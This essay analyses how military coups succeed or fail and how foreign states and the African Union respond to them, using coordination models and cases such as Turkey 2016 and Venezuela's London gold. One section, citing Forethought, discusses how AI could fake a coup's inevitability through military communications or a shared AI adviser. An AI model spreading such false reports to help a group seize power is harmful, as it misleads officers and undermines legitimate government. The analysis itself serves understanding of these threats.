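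The number of loyal officers matters too. Suppose an army has 100 officers, 75 indifferent and 25 loyal with a *b* of 2, and each takes *p* to be the share of the army that has joined so far. A false report that 60 have joined leads the 75 indifferent officers to join. The true share is now 0.75, so the loyal officers join as well. If 60 officers are indifferent and 40 are loyal, the same report leads only the 60 to join, and the loyal officers hold out, causing the split that everybody was trying to avoid.

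Loyalty also affects expectations. An indifferent colonel who knows that most of his colleagues are loyal expects them to resist, so he lowers his *p*. In the terms used earlier, propriety enters the sum as *b* and validity enters it through *p*.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, similarly argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Singh, more cautiously, told Democracy Paradox that long-standing democracies may also be better at catching plots early, and that nobody knows how much of their stability comes from legitimacy.

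Having survived past coup attempts can also protect a government. In the formal model from *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, Little (2017) assumes that officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived earlier attempts, they all know that it is relatively strong. They may then decide not to rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that nobody else will. Conversely, according to Singh's interview, officers have more reason to expect a coup to succeed where the last one did.

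### Why plotters want the radio station

Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private messages are bad at producing common knowledge. Suppose one colonel offers by text to join a coup if a second colonel will. She agrees, but she can't be sure that her reply arrived. He can confirm that it did, but he can't be sure that she got the confirmation. However many messages they send, whoever sent the last one can't be sure that it arrived.

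In practice, officers will act once they are nearly sure what the others will do. A plotter would need a great many phone calls to convince even two hundred officers to that degree, whereas an announcement on national radio at six in the morning lets each of them know what all the others are hearing. Singh thinks the wording matters too, and that plotters should announce that the army has already accepted the new government rather than spend their airtime on the crimes of the old one. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* gives his example of Hugo Chávez, whose attempted coup in Venezuela had widespread support but failed after the plotters broadcast a garbled message.

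Social media is a poor substitute for a broadcast, Singh says in an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups*. His example is Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader who called on the army to back him in 2019. A unit commander who saw Guaidó's tweet couldn't know how many other officers had seen it. Most of them probably didn't follow him, since following him would have marked them as traitors. Coups also happen in hours, and even viral posts spread more slowly than a broadcast.

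Guaidó also released a dawn video with soldiers and armoured vehicles behind him. The soldiers were low-ranking, so they did little to persuade anyone. Singh thought a senior officer at his side would have been more convincing. But Guaidó claimed to be acting as a civilian under the constitution, so he had to avoid the appearance of a military takeover, which made it harder to show the kind of support officers were looking for.

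### Does rank bring belief or battalions?

Singh found that higher-ranking coup plotters were more likely to succeed. He thinks this is because generals have the connections and influence to control what other officers hear, so they can make a coup seem already settled.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, identified 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers, classed as combat officers.

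Albrecht and colleagues sorted plotters by political position, not just rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led Egypt's coup of 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. They count him as an outsider in 1952 but an insider in 1954, because by then he sat on the ruling junta.

Sutton suggests a simpler explanation for the advantage of rank: senior officers command more force. He adds that Singh's statistical case rests on only two patterns, the plotters' rank and the outcome of earlier coups. Insiders may also be better at choosing when to strike.

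The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to explain by force alone. Orbach recounts Singh's argument that the plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The case shows that a bluff can work for the defenders too, but one case can't show that expectations usually beat force.

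On either explanation, the twelve would start from a very bad position. Combat officers have uniforms, soldiers and colleagues who know them, and their attempts still fail about 70% of the time. Albrecht and colleagues excluded attempts led by people outside the military.

### Whose announcement counts?

Singh thinks that officers' opinions of the government matter little once a coup is under way. Beth Rabinowitz, reviewing Singh's work in The Strategy Bridge, objects that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only if the army or the public already doubts the government's legitimacy. In one of Singh's own cases, the 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters caused enough confusion to discourage senior officers from opposing them, but middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

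Orbach finds a similar problem in Japan in February 1936, when junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers murdered several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's senior leaders seemed divided, and some officers were considering joining the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Officers regarded him as divine, so nobody important could keep supporting the rebels. The army took three more days to end the revolt only because its generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

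Singh's theory can explain part of this, since every officer could tell from the emperor's order what the others would do. But the order had that effect only because the officers already accepted his authority. The same order from a finance minister would probably have changed very few minds.

### Spain, 1981

King Juan Carlos had a similar, though much weaker, advantage in Spain. On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed the lower house of parliament and held its members at gunpoint. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. The plotters led other commanders to believe that the king supported the coup. He spent the evening telephoning regional commanders to tell them he did not, and shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks before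 dawn, and Tejero surrendered later that day.

The constitution made the king commander-in-chief, so a general who defied him was plainly a mutineer. The dictator Francisco Franco had also chosen the king as his successor, which gave officers who disliked democracy a reason to obey him. Both facts would have raised *b*. The broadcast should also have lowered *p*, because every officer now knew that the others had heard the king oppose the coup.

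It is hard to tell how much the broadcast itself added, because it came after hours of telephone calls, when most commanders had already kept their troops in barracks. Still, the plotters' use of the king's name suggests they thought officers wanted an order from somebody entitled to give it, as well as a likely winner to follow.

### Turkey, 2016

Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, count six military interventions in the country between 1950 and the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, four of them successful. The 2016 plotters seized the state broadcaster and used it to address the nation. Orbach thinks they did just what Singh would have recommended, but the coup still collapsed by the next day.

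RUSI, a British defence institute, concluded almost the opposite, that the plotters had no communications strategy. Both views are partly right, because holding a studio is of limited use while other channels still work. The plotters had failed to arrest President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan or the prime minister. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Erdoğan used a video call, broadcast by the channel CNN Türk, to urge his supporters into the streets. Officers trying to work out who was winning now had two conflicting accounts.

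The plotters also lacked the support of the army's most senior officer, chief of staff Hulusi Akar. They tried to persuade him to join them and then tried to force him, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*. He refused, and they held him hostage until officers opposed to the coup freed him. If Akar had endorsed the coup on television, the plotters could have presented it as the army's decision rather than a rebellion within it.

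Erdoğan's legal standing probably helped him most by leading even his opponents to reject the coup. Orbach reports that all the major opposition parties denounced it, which showed officers that people could dislike the president and still accept his right to govern. SETA, a think tank close to Erdoğan's government, published an argument that much of the public and the political class supported the military in 1960 and 1971, whereas in 2016 the press and the public resisted. It also accuses the opposition of silently approving of the coup, which is hard to reconcile with the parties' public statements.

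Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, which counts against Singh's view that street protests rarely stop a coup. But we can't tell from the evidence how much Erdoğan's having been elected mattered, as opposed to his being alive, free and on television. RUSI also warned that reliable details were scarce and that the government had a strong interest in shaping the story.

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol already held South Korea's highest office when he tried to seize more power by declaring martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.

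President Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law in South Korea suggests that position alone doesn't secure obedience. He was commander-in-chief, and GIGA (2025), a German research institute, says he had politicised the security services beforehand. South Korean presidents can also lawfully declare martial law, so soldiers couldn't dismiss his order as they might have dismissed a rebel colonel's. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that Yoon personally told special forces at the Assembly to stop legislators from voting to lift martial law.

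But lawmakers jumped over fences and slipped past the soldiers, and at 1:02 a.m. they voted 190 to 0 to overturn martial law. The Politic's *A Six-Hour Coup* explains that such a vote is binding if it has a majority. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

The vote took place only because the soldiers had already held back, so it can't explain their restraint. *How South Koreans Rejected Martial Law* (2024) describes protesters forming human barricades against them, and The Politic points out how damaging violence against citizens would have looked on live television. Soldiers may also have doubted that the order was legal. The constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law, and Yoon was telling the soldiers to stop it from using that power.

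In the coordination game, joining now means enforcing martial law and resisting means refusing to. Both sides began the night with some legal claim. If the claims roughly cancelled out, *b* was close to 0 and the threshold was 0.5. The vote removed most of Yoon's claim, and if that raised *b* to 2, officers would have needed a *p* above 0.7 to keep enforcing his decree. The vote probably also lowered *p*, because officers could assume their colleagues knew the result, and because members of Yoon's own party had voted against him. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody surveyed the officers that night. Yoon gave way three and a half hours after the vote, so the vote alone did not settle the matter.

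### Officials have more time

Civilian officials usually face less danger than officers, since a tax inspector can delay a form for a week less conspicuously than a colonel can hold back a tank battalion. Their opinion of the government therefore matters more in their choice. Suppose the penalty for ending up on the losing side is 1 for an official instead of 4. Joining is then worth 2*p* − 1 and resisting is worth 1 − 2*p* + *b*, so the threshold for joining becomes 0.5 + *b*/4. If *b* is 2, the threshold is 1, and the official will refuse to serve even a certain winner, while an officer with the same convictions would join at anything above 0.7.

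Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920 suggests how officials choose whom to obey (Orbach regrets that Singh's starting date excludes it). Rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not carry out his orders, the central bank would not release money to him, and a general strike shut down the city. He gave up after four days. A rule about whose signature releases public money helps in such a crisis because it gives every official the same reason to refuse, and each knows that the others have it. The rule would help less against a ruler who could threaten officials as severely as soldiers.

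### Could AI fake a victory?

Forethought notes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable, and that AI could help to create that impression. Someone might spread false news of success through military communications, or through an AI adviser on which many officers rely. If officers know that they all consult the same system, its advice could work rather like a broadcast, since each would have a good idea of what the others had heard. (Forethought also worries about AI systems that replace soldiers altogether, in which case there might be no officers left to persuade.)

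A false impression works only if it lasts until enough officers have acted on it to make it true. Meanwhile, officers check it by telephoning friends in other units, looking out of the window and waiting to hear from a commander they know. In the army of 75 indifferent and 25 loyal officers, the false report worked because officers joined before anyone had counted how many others had. If they had waited an hour and found that only ten had joined, *p* would have been 0.1 and nobody else would have followed.

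On 20 July 1944, the plotters against Hitler assured officers that the whole army had joined them. According to Orbach, this influenced many officers early in the afternoon. But the plotters had failed to take the radio stations, and later that day the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler was alive. The plotters kept claiming universal support, but the claim no longer sounded credible, and even some of their own supporters began to desert.

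Legitimacy probably affects how carefully officers check that orders are genuine. An officer who thinks the government is legitimate has good reason to ask for confirmation, while one who wants it gone may prefer not to. Once officers know that AI can imitate a general's voice, they may also doubt genuine messages, including a real president's appeal for help. An officer who trusts none of the messages will most likely keep obeying his usual commander, who was not one of the twelve.

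## How do foreign states decide who is a country's government?

After a coup, a foreign ministry also has to choose whom to deal with, but it is in much less danger than an army officer and has more time. It can keep its ambassador at home for a few months and see who ends up running the ports. Its choice can determine who may sell the country's gold, sign its treaties and speak for it at the United Nations (UN).

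### States and governments

A state is a legal person that continues from one ruler to the next, and a government is the group that acts for it. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A coup doesn't end the state or cancel its debts. If the twelve seized power in an existing country, other states would carry on recognising the country and would only have to decide whether the twelve spoke for it. If the twelve declared a new country on a stretch of somebody else's coast, they would need recognition as a state as well, which is harder to get. (Somaliland governed itself for more than thirty years before any UN member recognised it.)

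The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, relied on this distinction in a case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar. Myanmar's military had overthrown the elected government in February 2021, and both the military and the ousted government wanted to represent the country. At a hearing in 2022, the court let the military's team appear, and the court's president explained that the parties to such a case are states, not governments. On 19 November 2026, the court found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). Because the judgment binds the state, it would also bind the ousted government if that government returned to power.

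### Control, constitution or silence

The simplest test is effective control, meaning actual command of a territory and its administration. The classic case is the Tinoco arbitration. Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's war minister, seized power in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. The next government cancelled his contracts, including an oil concession to a British-owned company and a debt to the Royal Bank of Canada. Britain brought claims for both companies, although it had never recognised Tinoco.

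The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, chief justice of the United States and a former president, decided in 1923 that Tinoco had led a real government, because Tinoco had run the country for two years with little resistance. Taft accepted that other states' refusal to recognise a ruler could be evidence that the ruler lacked control. But the United States and others had refused mainly because they objected to how Tinoco took power, so Taft gave their refusal little weight.

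Britain still lost both claims. The oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution, and the bank knew he would use the money it paid out to live abroad. A lender to an unrecognised ruler therefore has some protection, but only if the loan funds the ordinary business of government. If the twelve borrowed to buy hospital supplies, a later government might well have to repay the loan, but it would have good reason to refuse if the money had paid for their escape.

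In 1907 Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed that American states instead refuse to recognise any government that came to power by revolution against the constitution. Five Central American republics put a version of this Tobar doctrine into a treaty that December, agreeing to withhold recognition until freely elected representatives had reorganised the country. The African Union now uses similar reasoning to suspend members after coups. This approach makes coups less attractive, but it requires states to interpret another country's constitution. If the usurper stays in power for ten years, it also leaves them without a recognised government to work with on problems such as epidemics.

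Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, thought it insulting for one country to pass judgement on another's government. In 1930 he announced that Mexico would keep or withdraw its diplomats without declaring whether it recognised a new government. Under this policy, known as the Estrada doctrine, a state can deal with an unpleasant regime without appearing to approve of it. But Mexico still had to decide whose diplomats to receive. It maintained relations with Spain's exiled republican government until 1977, nearly forty years after the republicans lost the civil war.

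If the twelve took over a capital and ran it competently, a state that based recognition on control might recognize them within a year or two. A state that followed the Tobar doctrine would wait for a free election, however well they governed. A state that followed the Estrada doctrine would make no statement about recognition, so others would have to infer its position from whether its ambassador stayed.

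### Embassies, visits and ranks

A government can signal its view of a foreign ruler through the rank of the diplomat it sends. A new ambassador presents a letter addressed to the head of state, so the government sending one has to decide who that is. A chargé d'affaires, the lower-ranking diplomat who runs an embassy without an ambassador, deals with the foreign ministry instead. By sending a chargé, a government can keep its embassy open and avoid an awkward ceremony with a ruler it dislikes.

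These signals are ambiguous, and governments often want them to be. In April 2021, staff loyal to Myanmar's military locked the ambassador, Kyaw Zwar Minn, out of his own embassy in London because he had criticised the coup. The British government condemned the bullying but accepted the military's notice that it had dismissed him. This gave the generals what they needed, control over who ran the embassy, without Britain endorsing the coup.

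A newcomer can also be photographed with foreign leaders, and may find this easier to arrange than getting an ambassador. A visit carries little risk for the host, who can explain it away afterwards. People at home, including officials wondering whether the newcomer will last, may still draw conclusions from the picture.

### Guaidó and the gold

Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in Venezuela's May 2018 presidential election, which many countries considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly announced that he had usurped the presidency. Under its reading of the constitution, this made the Assembly's president, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country. More than fifty states eventually recognised Guaidó, but Maduro kept control of the army, the ministries and the presidential palace.

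Britain had followed a policy much like Estrada's since 1980, but its recognition of Guaidó departed from it. The UK Supreme Court's *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) quotes a minister who called the recognition a "case specific exception". He gave two grounds: the Assembly had acted consistently with the constitution, and the circumstances were exceptional, with 3.6 million people having fled the country. The first ground is close to Tobar's test, and neither depends on who controlled Venezuela.

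The Bank of England held about $1.95 billion of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Guaidó appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad, while Maduro's board kept running the bank in Caracas. Both boards sent the Bank of England instructions, so it asked the courts which to obey.

One of the judges' three questions was whom Britain recognised. English courts follow the government's own statement on this, so that the country speaks with "one voice". Ministers had named Guaidó, which settled the question even though his lawyers accepted that Maduro had at least some control of Venezuela.

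The Supreme Court then held that an English court could not examine whether Guaidó's appointments were lawful in Venezuela. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that this is because English courts generally refuse to judge the official acts of a foreign government that Britain recognises. But Venezuela's highest court had already annulled the appointments, so the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide the remaining question of whether the Venezuelan judgments met the standards for recognition in England. In 2022 the lower court decided that they did not.

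Guaidó had now won on almost every point, but he never got to spend the gold. It was still in London when opposition legislators voted later that year to end his interim government. Recognition let him keep the gold from Maduro, but it gave him no way to govern any part of Venezuela. Britain had also limited what his title meant in practice. Maduro's ambassador stayed in her post, Britain kept its embassy in Caracas, and ministers refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative.

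### Venezuela after Maduro

American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In a letter dated 10 March, a senior State Department official wrote that she was the only head of state able to act for Venezuela, according to La República's *Gobierno de Trump reconoce formalmente a Delcy Rodríguez* (2026). He added that Washington would keep scrutinising transactions with her government and using its emergency economic powers.

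The letter went to the prosecutor in Maduro's trial in New York. Maduro maintains that he acted as president and wants the Venezuelan state to pay for his defence. In the letter, the official repeated that the United States had not recognised him since January 2019, according to Cooperativa's *EE.UU. reconoce a Delcy Rodríguez como jefa de Estado de Venezuela* (2026). In July the American government cited its recognition of Rodríguez to support her immunity from a civil lawsuit in Florida, as Perfil's *El gobierno de Trump pidió que la Justicia de EE.UU. otorgue inmunidad* (2026) reports. Recognition thus helped give two people who had served in the same government very different prospects in American courts.

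The United States recognized Rodríguez's government without approving of it or claiming that it was legitimate, because she could sign the oil agreements Washington wanted. In September a State Department spokeswoman said that a meeting between Rodríguez and President Donald Trump was not meant to give her government legitimacy, and pointed out that nobody had elected her, according to EFE's *EE. UU. descarta que reunión entre Trump y Rodríguez legitime al gobierno* (2026).

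Britain was more guarded, announcing that same month that it would again send an ambassador to Caracas but insisting that it recognised "States, not governments" and had not changed its view of the 2024 election (Reuters, *Britain upgrades diplomatic relations with Venezuela*, 2026). Britain was returning to its usual policy, to which it had made an exception by recognising Guaidó. The policy is convenient for diplomats, but it doesn't help a bank that needs to know whose signature to accept.

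An English judge faced this problem in 1992, when he had to decide whether an interim government of Somalia could claim the proceeds of a cargo of rice that had never reached Mogadishu. He asked whether it was the constitutional government, how much territory it administered and how stably, and what dealings Britain had with it. In marginal cases, he would also consider how many other states recognised it. Its claim failed because it controlled very little. Rodríguez would do much better on control and dealings with Britain, though her opponents could still dispute whether hers is the constitutional government.

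Folha de Pernambuco's *Delcy Rodríguez exige que Banco da Inglaterra devolva ouro da Venezuela* reports that the gold had not moved by late October, when she demanded it back. It was by then worth up to $4 billion, according to *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold* (Padinger, 2026). Perfil's *Venezuela exigió al Banco de Inglaterra la devolución inmediata de sus reservas* reports that her government and former opposition legislators have agreed to claim it together through a joint delegation. This may help her more than another ambassador would, because the Bank of England went to court over conflicting instructions from two boards and would have much less reason to do so if it received only one set.

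### How the UN fills a seat

Every UN member has one seat in the General Assembly, so the UN can't deal with two rival governments at once, as Britain did with Venezuela's. It decides who may sit there through a routine that normally attracts no attention:

1. Before the annual session, each country's head of state, head of government or foreign minister sends the UN Secretary-General a letter, known as credentials, naming its delegates.
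2. The Assembly appoints nine member states to a Credentials Committee, which examines the letters.
3. If two authorities send letters for the same country, the committee can recommend accepting one of them, rejecting either or both, or putting off the decision. A delegate whose credentials another member disputes keeps the seat provisionally in the meantime.
4. The committee reports to the full Assembly, which can adopt its recommendation or decide something else.

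The Assembly has a good deal of freedom at the last step. Under a 1950 resolution, members should consider rival claims in light of the UN Charter and the circumstances of each case, so they can consider both whether a government controls the country and whether it came to power constitutionally. In 1971 the Assembly transferred China's seat from the government in Taiwan to the one in Beijing. In 1974 it rejected the credentials of South Africa's apartheid government, even though that government controlled the country, and the Assembly's president then barred the delegation from taking part. A dispute over Cambodia in 1997 left the country's seat empty.

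The UN Credentials Committee usually prefers to postpone decisions about disputed governments. China, Russia and the United States nearly always sit on it, and a vote would force them to take sides publicly and make at least one of them lose. They can all agree to postpone without making their disagreements public.

But postponing a decision favours whoever already has the seat. If the twelve seized a capital, AI could write their letter to the UN naming their own envoy in seconds, but the ousted foreign minister could send a competing letter. If the UN put off choosing between them, the old envoy would stay.

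### Myanmar's two governments

Kyaw Moe Tun, Myanmar's UN ambassador, has kept his seat for more than five years because the UN has repeatedly deferred deciding who represents the country. On 26 February 2021 he asked the General Assembly for the strongest possible action against the coup, and the military dismissed him the next day. That August the UN Credentials Committee received one letter from the military's foreign ministry and another from him, and its chair proposed deferring the decision. The Assembly agreed without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. The committee postponed the decision again in 2022, along with decisions on rival claims from Afghanistan and Libya, and was still postponing it in 2024.

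The military tried to look more acceptable in the meantime. It held an election without Aung San Suu Kyi's party, which the authorities had dissolved after it won the previous election by a landslide. The junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, then retired as head of the armed forces and became civilian president in April 2026. Tobar's test calls for an election, although under the 1907 treaty it had to be free.

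Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* reports that in September Myanmar's foreign ministry called Kyaw Moe Tun's position "merely a temporary arrangement" and said the yearly deferrals of a decision on his credentials had never recognised him. The ministry was probably right that, legally, the deferrals did not recognise him. Reuters' *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* reports that the ministry also said it was seeking legal action against him through Interpol, the international police organisation.

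The review left him in place as ambassador. Radio Free Asia's Burmese service reported on 2 December that the UN had put off the decision until the following year. The Burmese broadcaster DVB reported instead that the committee had confirmed him without a vote, in a document dated 18 November. Campaigners welcomed the outcome as a public rejection of Min Aung Hlaing. A deferral fits the pattern since 2021 better, and it would have been easier for China and Russia to accept, since both back the military and sat on the committee. If the decision was a deferral, the UN has not rejected anyone and the military can apply again in 2027.

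The seat lets Kyaw Moe Tun vote and speak, but it doesn't extend to the whole UN system. Myanmar's place at the Human Rights Council was empty in 2022, according to TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat*. When rival delegations arrived at a conference held by UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, in October 2025, UNCTAD accredited neither and waited for guidance from New York. People in military-held areas still have to go to military-controlled offices for a birth certificate or an import licence.

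Neighbouring governments have been more willing to deal with Min Aung Hlaing, though not always in public. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional bloc that includes Myanmar, stopped inviting him to its summits in 2021 and asked for a non-political representative instead. But the leaders of China and India both met him in 2025. Both countries share long borders with Myanmar, and an exiled government can't police those borders or protect a pipeline. In September 2026 China was still supplying his government with weapons and diplomatic cover. Since becoming president, he has campaigned for wider recognition. His new title makes it easier for other governments to host him, because they can now describe him as a civilian head of state, but it did not get his envoy into the General Assembly.

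### What recognition unlocks

A new ruler has to ask different people for each of the benefits, and they may give different answers.

| Benefit | Who decides | What happened in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves abroad | The bank that holds them, or a court | Guaidó won in court, but the gold stayed in London |
| Loans | Lenders, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Rodríguez's government ended a seven-year freeze with the IMF |
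| Courts | Judges, who often follow their own government's view | Washington supported immunity for Rodríguez but not for Maduro |
| Treaties | The other parties and the body that keeps the treaty | Guaidó's side rejoined a regional defence treaty in 2019 without an army to honour it |
| Passports | Border officials in each country | The United States accepted expired passports that Guaidó had extended, but he could not issue new ones |
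| A UN seat | The General Assembly | Myanmar's ousted government kept it |

Money is probably the benefit of recognition that a new ruler would notice first. In March 2020 the IMF turned down Maduro's request for $5 billion to deal with the pandemic because its members did not agree on who governed Venezuela. After the IMF resumed relations with Caracas in 2026, Venezuela drew $346 million from its own reserves there to repair earthquake damage, as Padinger reports.

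A newly empowered group that was already rich could manage without such funds for longer than most juntas can. If the twelve earned their income from software, they could pay a country's nurses out of their own accounts. But they would still depend on foreign officials for anything that has to work across a border, such as a passport, which immigration officers in other countries could refuse to accept.

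## Do penalties for coups change what happens afterwards?

A foreign ministry that dislikes a coup can simply decline to recognise the new rulers. The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, also has penalties meant to deter coups and to push plotters who succeed back out of office. Soldiers have taken power in at least eight member states since 2020, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether the penalties work.

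### What the rules require

The AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, usually accepted whoever controlled the capital. The World Peace Foundation's *Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2016) traces the move away from this practice to 1997, when the organisation's ministers proposed ways to restore constitutional order after a coup in Sierra Leone. By then, many African governments had come to power through elections and needed protection from their own armies.

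The Lomé Declaration of July 2000 turned this into a general rule. It covers military coups against elected governments, takeovers by mercenaries or rebels, and incumbents who lose an election and refuse to leave. The organisation condemns the takeover and suspends the government from its decision-making bodies, although the country remains a member and still owes its dues. If the new rulers do not restore constitutional order within six months, they face penalties such as visa bans and trade restrictions.

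The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, which came into force in 2012, is stricter. It makes it a fifth offence to change the constitution in a way that prevents a democratic change of government. It also requires the AU's 15-member Peace and Security Council to suspend a government immediately if diplomacy fails. Article 25(4) bars those who carried out the takeover from holding responsible posts in the country's political institutions. It also bars them from standing in the election that restores democracy; otherwise, they could satisfy the demand for an election by winning it themselves.

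The charter's list of offences isn't exhaustive, so the council could probably suspend the twelve even if they took over a government without violence. They would then have to hand power to somebody else or defy Article 25(4).

### Did the rules reduce the number of coups?

In *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état* (2014), Issaka Souaré counts 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 happened before 1990, 15 between 1990 and the Lomé Declaration, and 10 after the declaration. The table converts these counts into yearly rates and adds a count for 2020 to 2025 that excludes Chad's disputed case.

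| Period | Successful coups | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2025 | At least 10 | 1.7 |

The largest fall in coups came after the Lomé Declaration, not when the Cold War ended. In a statistical analysis, *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) similarly concluded that coup activity had declined meaningfully and that the African Union (AU) had affected it even more than the end of the Cold War. The AU also seemed to deter coups just as well in countries where they had expected it to have little leverage.

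That last result is slightly awkward for their explanation, because if plotters fear penalties, the rules should work best where the penalties would hurt most. Plotters may have feared the AU less than the donors who followed its lead. But another change across the continent after 2000, such as faster economic growth, could also have reduced coups everywhere.

Mali had coups in 2020 and 2021, although by 2017 the problem of coups in Africa had seemed nearly solved. Schiel and Powell (2017) noted in *Silent Guns* that the continent had gone two years without even an attempted coup, after more than 200 attempts since the 1950s. In October 2017 Kamissa Camara, who later became Mali's foreign minister, suggested that "the time for coups is over", according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute.

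Since 2020 the yearly rate of coups in Africa has returned to its pre-1990 level. The risk for any one country is still lower than it was then, because far fewer African states were independent in the 1950s. The AU's rules didn't change in 2020, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. Perhaps plotters noticed that the AU was enforcing the rules less firmly, or perhaps the rules had always deterred fewer plotters than the earlier figures suggested.

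### Do hostile reactions bring a junta down?

Once people have seized power, it matters more to them whether condemnation will shorten their rule. In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) used events data (records of who did what to whom) to compare how states, international organisations and people at home reacted to coups with how long each coup leader stayed in power. They describe international responses as having a "profound" influence, especially when they came from strong actors. They also found tentative signs that individual states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations afterwards, which would be encouraging for the AU.

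Thyne and Hitch (2020), in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, looked instead at what kind of government followed. They argue that support from democratic states gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections, which help them keep that support and gain legitimacy at home. Leaders who face condemnation tend to become more authoritarian to survive. Their results indicate that outside reactions play a key role in how democratic a coup regime becomes.

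The two studies suggest that foreign governments face a difficult trade-off. Condemning a coup may bring some juntas down sooner but make those that survive more repressive, while friendly treatment may encourage elections but also help the people who staged the coup stay in power.

Foreign states don't choose their reactions at random, which weakens both findings. Suppose there are 100 juntas, 50 shaky and 50 solid, and that 40% of the shaky ones and 80% of the solid ones will last five years whatever foreign states do. If foreign states condemn 40 of the shaky juntas but only 10 of the solid ones, then 24 of the 50 condemned juntas will last five years, or 48%, compared with 36 of the other 50, or 72%. Condemnation would seem to shorten a junta's life considerably, even though it had no effect.

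States have good reason to behave this way. They risk little by condemning a ruler who will probably be gone within months, but offending one who will control a border or a mine for ten years can harm their interests. In 2021, for example, Chad's army installed the late president's son and suspended the constitution, but the AU never suspended the country, which was an important military ally against jihadists.

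Bias in the opposite direction could make punishment look useless or even helpful to juntas. The AU normally suspends a country until it holds an election, so juntas that last longer receive more punishment. Thyne and Hitch's argument has a similar problem, since democratic states may support a junta because it already plans to hold elections.

Researchers can reduce these problems by counting only reactions from the first few weeks and by comparing juntas that looked equally strong at the start. But a diplomat in the country may know that the air force is unhappy, which no dataset will record. Hidaka and Kushima examine why protests, condemnation and sanctions vary so much from one coup to another. Better answers to that question would also make studies of these reactions' effects more convincing.

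The coups since 2020 provide few cases to compare, and several of the regimes are still in power, so nobody knows how long they will last. For now, the individual cases are more informative than comparisons across them, though they can't provide an average effect.

### Guinea

On 5 September 2021, special forces under Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé of Guinea. Condé had won the country's first free presidential election in 2010, but in 2020 he changed the constitution and used the change to win a third term. This was arguably the fifth offence listed in the charter, but the AU did not suspend Guinea over it. The AU did suspend Guinea within a week of the coup, which was the first offence on the list. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, also suspended Guinea and imposed travel bans and asset freezes on the junta's members.

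The junta's transitional charter, issued that month, barred Doumbouya from standing in the elections that would end the transition. In 2022 the junta agreed with ECOWAS to hand over power by the end of 2024, but missed the deadline. In September 2025 voters approved a new constitution that omitted the ban and required presidential candidates to live in Guinea. The residency rule excluded Cellou Dalein Diallo, the main opposition leader, who was in exile.

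Doumbouya won the election of 28 December 2025 with about 87% of the vote. Opposition candidates alleged widespread irregularities, and a civil society group called the vote a "charade", according to Africanews. Doumbouya had banned demonstrations, and the authorities had arrested some of his rivals and put others on trial or driven them into exile. In January 2026 the AU lifted its sanctions, praised the "successful organization" of the election and congratulated him.

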